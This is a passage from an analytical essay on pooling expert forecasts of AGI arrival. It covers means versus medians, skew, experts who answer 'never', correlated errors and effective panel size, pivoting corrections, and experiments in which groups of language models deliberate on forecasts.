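Suppose the organiser asks the same seven experts for the probability of AGI within four years. Their answers, from the expert with the earliest date to the one with the latest, are 50%, 35%, 25%, 15%, 8%, 2% and 1%. These figures are illustrative, but they fit the dates, because the expert whose 50% date is four years away says 50% and those with later dates say less. The mean is about 19%.

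The right answer to this question is 100% if AGI arrives in time and 0% if it doesn't. If AGI arrives in time, only the first three experts are on the same side of the mean as the truth, so φ is 3/7 and, under the rule, the experts should not discuss their forecasts. For the dates, φ is 5/7, so under the rule they should.

| AGI arrives | φ for dates | φ for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Within 4 years | 5/7 | 3/7 |
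| After 4 years but within 20 | 5/7 | 4/7 |
| After more than 20 years | 2/7 | 4/7 |

The experts who said 10 and 14 years cause the conflict. Their dates are earlier than the mean date, but their probabilities, 15% and 8%, are lower than the mean probability. If the expert who said 10 is central and everyone moves a third of the way towards that expert's answers, the mean date falls from 20 years to 16.7 and the mean probability falls from 19.4% to 18%. If AGI then arrives within four years, the discussion has made the date forecast more accurate and the probability forecast less accurate.

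The direction of the skew often depends on the deadline. Probabilities for an early deadline are usually right-skewed, with many people near zero and a few much higher, but for a late deadline the skew often reverses. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey about a different milestone, AI with subjective experience. Across AI researchers and the public, the mean probability by 2025 was 12% and the median 1%, while by 2070 the mean was 62% and the median 70%. Adamczewski found the same crossover in every AI milestone he plotted. The rule therefore favours discussion if the event doesn't happen by an early deadline, or if it does happen by a late one.

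Experts can also split into camps. Adamczewski found that many experts put the probability that AI would be able to do every occupation by 2080 or 2100 close to zero, and many others put it close to 100%. The mean falls between the two camps, so φ is roughly the share of experts in the camp that turns out to be right.

Real experts are less consistent than the seven in the example. In the 2023 survey, half the researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of AI that could do every task, and their median was 20 years. The other half estimated the probability of such AI within a given number of years. Their median was only 30% for 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. The form of the question therefore moved the typical 50% date by about twenty years.

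An organiser can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the effect differs between surveys. Asking for probabilities made forecasts later in the survey of researchers, but flatter in the survey on subjective experience. In the latter, people who gave probabilities had a mean of 20% for 2025 and 55% for 2060, compared with 4% and 61% from the curves of those who gave dates.

### Reporting a median

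AI forecasters often report medians. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the median of the forecasters' medians, and Murphy and colleagues mostly report medians for the LEAP panel. They use means when each expert divides 100% among several outcomes, because medians might not add up to 100%.

Using the median removes some of the conflict between dates and probabilities. Adamczewski notes that if every expert supplies a complete probability curve, taking the median year at each probability gives the same curve as taking the median probability at each year. For the seven experts, the median 50% date is 10 years away, and the median probability of AGI within 10 years is 50%.

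φ offers no help with a median, though. Three of the seven experts are below 10 and three are above, and much the same is true of any panel. The share on the truth's side is always close to one half.

Discussion can also improve the mean while making the median worse. In the earlier example, where AGI is 12 years away and everyone moves a third of the way towards the central expert, five of the seven experts would improve the mean if they were central. The median improves only if the expert who said 14 is central, when it rises from 10 to 11.3. It stays the same if the expert who said 10 is central, and moves further from the truth if any of the other five is. An organiser who follows the rule and holds a discussion because φ is 5/7, but then publishes the median, will probably publish a worse forecast than they would have without the discussion.

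Almaatouq and colleagues explain that centralised influence helps on skewed questions mainly by reducing the weight on extreme answers. A median does most of this without discussion, so the case for discussing such questions is weaker when the organiser already uses a median.

### What the panel sees

As in Zürich, the average that the organiser shows can pull a panel's answers towards it. If the organiser shows the seven experts their mean, 20 years, and everyone moves 30% of the way towards it, the mean stays at 20 but the median rises:

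0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 years

The published median moves three years later even though the experts have seen only a summary of their own answers and learned nothing new about AI. After two more rounds of the same feedback, it reaches 16.6 years.

If the organiser shows the median instead, the median stays at 10 and the mean falls to 17. The later median is more accurate than the original if AGI is more than 11.5 years away, and the earlier mean is more accurate than the original if AGI is less than 18.5 years away. Showing the average that will be published at least keeps it from drifting, if everyone moves the same proportion of the way toward it.

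Real people don't all move by the same proportion. In the experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, another person's answer had the most influence when it was moderately different from the participant's own. Participants paid little attention to a very different answer unless the other person was much more confident. An expert who said 8 years might therefore largely ignore a colleague who said 68, and anyone who saw a mean of 1,310 years would probably ignore it too. This gives panels some protection from extreme answers, but not from a mean that is only moderately too late.

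### Averaging logarithms

Another way to handle skew is the geometric mean, which the Zürich experimenters used. It averages the logarithms of the forecasts and converts the result back to years. For the seven experts it is 12.8 years, between the median and the ordinary mean. If the last expert's forecast doubles from 68 years to 136, the ordinary mean rises by almost ten years and the geometric mean by 1.3.

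On this scale, forecasts of 5 and 20 years are equally wrong if AGI arrives in 10. That suits an organiser who thinks a two-year error matters much more when AGI is three years away than when it is fifty.

Logarithms also remove most of the skew, which is what makes φ informative. Four of the seven forecasts are below the geometric mean of 12.8 years and three are above it, so φ is 4/7 if AGI arrives sooner than that and 3/7 if it arrives later. Neither value gives much reason to choose one format over another. The two scales can even disagree. If AGI takes 15 years, the ordinary mean is too late and φ is 5/7, but the geometric mean is too early and φ is 3/7.

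The same thing happens with probabilities. The usual counterpart of the geometric mean is the geometric mean of the odds, where a probability of 50% becomes odds of 1 and 20% becomes 0.25. Converted back to a probability, this mean is about 11% for the seven experts, compared with an ordinary mean of 19%, so the expert who said 15% is now above the average instead of below it. If AGI arrives within four years, switching to this mean raises φ from 3/7 to 4/7 and the rule favours discussion again, although the experts' answers are unchanged.

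To take the geometric mean of forecast dates, the organiser has to use the number of years remaining, because the logarithms of calendar years such as 2030 and 2094 are almost identical. An expert who thinks AGI already exists would answer zero years, which makes the geometric mean zero whatever the others say. The geometric mean of odds has a similar problem with probabilities of 0% and 100%, which many researchers in the 2023 survey gave. Replacing them with less extreme figures makes the calculation possible, but Adamczewski found that the result depended heavily on which replacements he chose.

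### Experts who answer "never"

Some experts answer "never" instead of giving a date. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, according to Müller and Bostrom. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a later poll of fellows of a leading AI association, in which 25% said superintelligence would never arrive.

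Müller and Bostrom counted "never" answers but left them out of their averages. This can perversely make the mean date earlier when an expert becomes more doubtful about AGI. If the expert who said 68 years switches to "never" and the organiser drops that answer, the panel's mean falls from 20 years to 12.

A median can include "never" as the latest possible answer. With the seven experts, the median stays at 10. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4% answered "never" for the 50% date, so including them would hardly have changed the median. For the 90% date, 16.5% answered "never", and including them would have moved the median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers. Many of these people probably still thought advanced AI was possible. Someone who gives it an 80% chance of ever arriving has a 50% date but no 90% date, so "never" is the only correct answer for the 90% date.

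The same care applies to LEAP's median year of 2050, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a date only on the assumption that the panel recognises AGI before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives the unconditional ones:

| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
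| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability therefore reaches 50% around 2057, seven years later than the headline date. This estimate is approximate because it assumes the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065 and combines medians that may come from different experts.

A mean date can't be calculated from these answers, because nobody has said when AGI would arrive in the remaining 20% of cases, or whether it would arrive at all. The organiser could assign those cases an arbitrary late year, but every century added to that year would make the mean twenty years later. Without a mean date, φ has no value, so the rule can't be applied to LEAP's dates. It could still be applied to the probability of AGI by a fixed year, since an expert who thinks AGI will never arrive can answer 0%.

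## Small panels of experts who share information

Becker and colleagues tested φ on groups of 20, but panels on AI timelines may be smaller. Twelve experts finished the Delphi by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and each side of the debate on AI risk had eleven people. In groups of that size, φ depends heavily on who happens to take part.

### Ten people from a larger field

Suppose an organiser uses a large survey to predict φ for a panel that has yet to meet, and 60% of the surveyed experts are on the same side of the mean as the truth. If the organiser picks ten experts at random, there is about a 17% chance that four or fewer will be on that side, giving the panel the opposite majority to the field. There is a 20% chance of an even split and only a 63% chance that the panel will have the same majority as the field. The chance of an opposite majority falls to about 13% for panels of 20 and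 6% for panels of 50.

These figures are slightly too favorable, because φ depends on the panel's own mean, which also varies by chance. The log-normal curve that fits the middle of the 2023 survey has a median of 20 years and a mean of 31. The mean of ten forecasts drawn from it would typically differ from 31 by about 12 years. If AGI takes 25 years, it will arrive before the field's mean date, but about a third of ten-person panels will have a mean below 25. For those panels, AGI will arrive after their mean date, and φ will usually be low instead of high.

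An organiser who waits for the first estimates can at least see the panel's two possible values of φ. Choosing a format in advance, based on a survey or an earlier panel, is riskier.

R, which compares how well a normal and a log-normal curve fit the estimates, is also unreliable in small groups. Almaatouq and colleagues had an average of nearly 290 estimates per question. With the seven experts who said 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 30 and 68 years, one or two people determine the result. The best-fitting log-normal curve makes their answers about 70 times as likely as the best-fitting normal curve does. That ratio falls to about 7 without the expert who said 68, and to 1.2 without the one who said 30 as well. An organiser could estimate the shape more reliably by asking the same experts several similar questions, provided that their answers about AGI have the same shape as their answers to the other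 questions.

### Recruitment sets φ

Experts rarely come from a random draw, and different recruiting grounds have very different views. 80,000 Hours lists the year by which five groups gave AGI a 25% chance:

- leaders of AI companies: 2026
- Metaculus forecasters: 2027
- Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI: about 2029
- published AI researchers: about 2032
- superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament: 2047

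Some of the gap exists because the groups answered at different times, between 2022 and early 2025, and didn't all use the same definition. 80,000 Hours also points out that company leaders are practically selected for being bullish on AI, that Metaculus and Samotsvety seem to attract people who are unusually interested in it, and that the superforecasters knew less about AI.

If an organiser invites people from two such camps, the number invited from each largely determines φ. Suppose everyone in one camp says 8 years and everyone in the other says 40. With six people from the early camp and four from the late one, the mean is 20.8 years, and φ is 6/10 if AGI arrives in 12 years. If the organiser replaces two early experts with two late ones, the mean rises to 27.2 years and φ falls to 4/10, although nothing about AI has changed. With five people from each camp, φ is one half whenever AGI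 arrives, so the rule provides no guidance.

An organiser who expects AGI soon probably knows more people who agree, and will tend to invite them. They will also tend to think the panel's mean forecast is too late. Both tendencies make the rule favour discussion, so its recommendation may reflect little more than the organiser's own opinion.

### The effective number of experts

A larger panel reduces sampling error, but it adds less information than its size suggests if the experts make similar mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

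Let σ² be the variance of each expert's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two experts. The variance of the mean of n forecasts is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent experts it would be σ²/n. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) finds the effective number of experts by asking how many independent ones would give the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

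However large the panel, this number can't exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 20 experts | 272 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The Delphi by Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the mean of their forecasts is barely more accurate than the mean from a panel of 20. When each expert's forecast is typically off by 12 years, the mean of 20 forecasts will be off by about 7 years and the mean of 272 by about 6.6. If the errors were independent, the mean of 272 would be off by less than a year.

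Nobody knows ρ for AGI dates, and 0.3 is only an illustration. To measure it, researchers need many questions with known answers. Such questions exist for language models, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models acting as judges had a correlation of about 0.39 and were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The first five accounted for 90% of that. An organiser could estimate ρ for AI experts in the same way from their short-range forecasts, though the correlation may differ for longer-range ones.

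The formula is simplest if every pair of experts has the same correlation, which *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) explicitly assumes for panels of language models. In practice, colleagues probably share more errors than strangers do. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between people at the same organisation and 0.1 between people at different ones. Twenty experts from two organisations, ten from each, are then worth 2.7 independent experts, while twenty from ten organisations, two from each, are worth 5.9. Recruiting from more organisations helps far more here than adding 250 people from the same two would.

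Panels with the same effective number can still behave very differently. *The Phases of Hierarchy* considers a group whose members all copy one common answer some of the time and otherwise judge independently. If AI experts did this on 30% of questions, their correlation would be 0.3. A large panel of reasonably accurate experts would then be nearly perfect when they judged independently, which is most of the time, and no better than one person when they copied. An organiser who asked a single question about AGI couldn't tell which of the two had happened.

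### The error that everyone shares

The effective number applies only to errors that differ in direction from one question to the next. If experts' forecasts are too late on every question, averaging them does not reduce that bias. With a constant bias of ten years added to the example with a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of the mean is 12.2 years for 20 experts and 12.0 years for 272.

Todd scored AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that nearly every group had expected too little progress, which is good evidence that forecasters share errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a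 programming test, Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd also cites hedging as a reason for the mistakes. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and so underestimated progress when the faster trend continued. Anyone else who hedged the same way would have made the same mistake, even without talking to Todd.

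For the same reason, these misses can't show that forecasters will always be too slow. They may mostly reflect a single surprise, in which case a dozen missed benchmarks are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent misses would be. Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports better results for another group, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. That group's median was still too low by about 13 percentage points on a test of computer use and by 20 on Cybench.

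An organiser can reasonably conclude that a panel's errors in forecasting AGI will be correlated, but has less reason to assume that the panel's mean forecast will be too late.

### First estimates that aren't first

AI experts may already share errors before a panel begins, because they have read many of the same papers, seen the forecasts on Metaculus and heard the most prominent advocates of short and long timelines. Their first estimates on the panel therefore come after years of public discussion, which may have been highly centralised.

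*Bridging Dependence* (2026) calculates how much correlation one opinion leader can create. Suppose each expert answering a yes-or-no question copies the leader with probability π and otherwise decides alone. If the experts are about as accurate as the leader, the correlation between any two of them is π². At π = 0.3 it is only 0.09, and a large panel could still be as informative as eleven independent experts. A correlation of 0.3 would require each expert to copy the leader about 55% of the time. That seems high for a single leader, but several advocates with similar views could easily have that much combined influence on an expert who reads them.

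The theory behind φ and R does not account for this earlier influence. Almaatouq and colleagues assume that people make their first estimates independently, and Becker and colleagues assume the same in using DeGroot's model. The assumption is plausible when strangers guess the number of attacks on civilians in Yemen, since they have probably never discussed it, but AI experts' first estimates are not independent.

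For example, suppose the seven experts' forecasts, with their mean of 20 years, are what they would have said in isolation. Before reporting to the organiser, each expert reads a well-known advocate's forecast of 5 years and moves 30% of the way towards it. The organiser then receives forecasts from 4.3 to 49.1 years, with a mean of 15.5. If AGI takes 18 years, φ falls from 5/7 to 2/7 because the experts read the advocate. The organiser cannot tell that this has happened, having seen only the later forecasts.

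If the advocate also joins the panel, the mean of all eight forecasts is 14.2 years. Although the mean weights each forecast equally, the advocate has about 39% of the influence on it before the panel has any discussion. Of that, 12.5 percentage points come from the advocate's own forecast, and the rest comes through the other seven. This is close to the influence of the central person in a seven-person star network.

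The laboratory experiments also measure the effect of learning others' views for the first time, whereas AI experts have already exchanged views many times. Seeing colleagues' numbers may help these experts less, because they have already seen similar ones. It may also do more harm, because an expert can mistake the advocate's opinion, repeated by seven colleagues, for seven separate confirmations.

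Organisers can preserve some independence if they control what forecasters see. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, ran experiments with Estimize, a site where people forecast company earnings. The consensus was more accurate when forecasters could not see other people's forecasts, and the site switched to hiding them in November 2015. The organiser of an AI panel can avoid sending out other forecasts in advance, but can't undo the influence of those the experts have already read. It might help to ask each expert for two dates, one based on their own analysis and one that takes other people's opinions into account. The first would still not be fully independent, but a large gap between the two would show that the expert was deferring a lot to others.

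### Correcting for shared information

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) describes a way to reduce the weight of shared information without discussion. Each person gives their own estimate and guesses the average estimate of everyone else. The method is called pivoting because it moves the group's mean away from the average guess.

Suppose public information about AI points to AGI in 10 years. Each expert also has private evidence, which points to 16 years on average, and that average is correct. Each expert gives the public information and their private evidence equal weight, so the mean forecast is 13 years. This is too early because every forecast includes the same public information, and averaging doesn't cancel its error.

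Now each expert guesses what the others will say. They know the public information, but not their colleagues' private evidence, and their best guess at what that evidence shows is their own forecast, on average 13 years. They therefore expect colleagues to land halfway between 10 and 13, at 11.5. The gap between 13 and 11.5 reveals which way the private evidence points. The simplest pivot adds that gap to the mean once:

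13 + (13 − 11.5) = 14.5 years

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, adds it twice, which in this example gives exactly 16. Under the model's assumptions, this is the largest correction that, in a very large crowd, never has a higher expected squared error than the plain mean. Rilling tested this method on twelve datasets, including guesses about calories, grocery prices and basketball. It beat the plain mean on all twelve, and on eight of them it was the most accurate of seven methods. For calories, it reduced the typical error by about 9%.

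The method suits AGI forecasts in that it needs no track record. But the smallest crowd in Rilling's data had 46 people, and the correction magnifies noise in a small panel. If one of ten experts changes a forecast from 20 years to 68, the mean rises by 4.8 years and Rilling's corrected mean by 14.4, unless the guesses about others' forecasts change too. The experts could also look up recent surveys instead of guessing. Their guesses might then match the panel's mean, and the correction would be zero. And if their private evidence is biased in the same direction as the public information, pivoting can't find the truth, because the panel's answers contain no sign of it.

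### Private knowledge and confidentiality

Still, a good argument for discussion is that it lets experts share what only some of them know. If they have already absorbed the same public information, averaging their forecasts adds little, and private information is the main thing left to gain. For example, an employee of an AI company may have seen unpublished results from a model in training. Sharing one such result could improve the panel's forecast more than adding fifty forecasts based on public benchmarks, and the employee can't explain it by giving only a number.

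Recent experience partly supports this reply. 80,000 Hours notes that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems, and Todd found their forecasts more accurate than most. Developments they predicted within six months generally took six to eighteen months. Their accuracy may come from private knowledge, or from habitual optimism in a period when optimistic forecasts did well. They also need to raise funds, which gives them a reason to sound optimistic.

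The experts would still have to share what they know, and hidden-profile studies show that groups often fail to do so. They would also need to start with different evidence. In Bauer and Haret's model, large groups tend to recover from misleading early arguments because members gather their evidence independently, so somebody is likely to hold each missing piece. If every member has read the same papers, more discussion can't bring out findings from any others.

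Confidentiality limits discussion more directly, because employees usually can't describe unreleased models to people outside the company, especially when competitors are on the panel. Anonymity doesn't solve this, because a detailed result can identify the company behind it. The forecast itself may also be sensitive. In the economic model in *Privacy, Voting, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, experts weigh the benefit of a better decision against the loss of privacy from revealing what they really believe. Adding experts then no longer reliably improves the decision unless the organiser designs the vote to reduce that loss.

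An underrated advantage of numeric exchange is that an expert who can't mention an unpublished result can still give a forecast that takes it into account, and can refuse to revise it when others disagree. But if the others see a forecast of four years that doesn't change, they can't tell whether the expert knows something or is merely stubborn, so they may give it too little weight or too much. Naming the expert's employer gives them a clue to what the forecast is based on, but also a reason to suspect hype.

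Discussion is therefore most useful for private knowledge that experts are free to share, such as how slowly hospitals adopt software or why a particular benchmark is misleading. If experts have confidential information, the organiser could interview them separately and ask how far it has moved their forecast date, without asking what it is.

### What groups of language models suggest

Two studies have tested whether discussion helps only when the members differ. They used copies of a language model because experimenters can't give people identical knowledge.

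Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave groups of three models 202 questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament. Each model made a forecast, read the forecasts and reasoning of the other two, and then revised its own. When the group consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with the same background information, this exchange reduced the median forecast's log loss, an error measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, by about 4% (P = 0.017). Groups of three copies of one model did not improve and may have become slightly worse.

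The gain is small, and Schneider and Schramm ran four such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would require a P value below 0.0125. They had also planned to give each model different facts to test whether models pool private knowledge. But those facts didn't make forecasts more accurate even when the models worked alone, so the models had no useful information to share.

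The 2026 experiment with the jar of disks, by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, and another in which the models reviewed scientific papers showed the same contrast. The researchers also had mixed groups forecast 44 results at the football World Cup. Averages of the groups' agreed forecasts were more accurate than averages of separate forecasts on 31 of the 44. Google's model alone did better still, although it had been the weakest of the three at reviewing papers. An organiser could not have known in advance which model to trust, and is in much the same position with AI experts.

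These results fit the idea that people with the same information and habits of thought gain little from talking to each other. They also offer some encouragement for panels whose members have much of the same information, since models from different companies presumably learn from much of the same text and still benefited from an exchange.

The evidence is only suggestive for people, though. The models had no confidential results to protect or public forecasts to defend, and the researchers told them to examine one another's reasoning or seek agreement. The comparison with copies also has no human equivalent, because two experts who have read all the same reports still differ in training, experience and temperament. A panel of AI experts must fall somewhere between three copies of one model and three different models, but the experiments don't show where.
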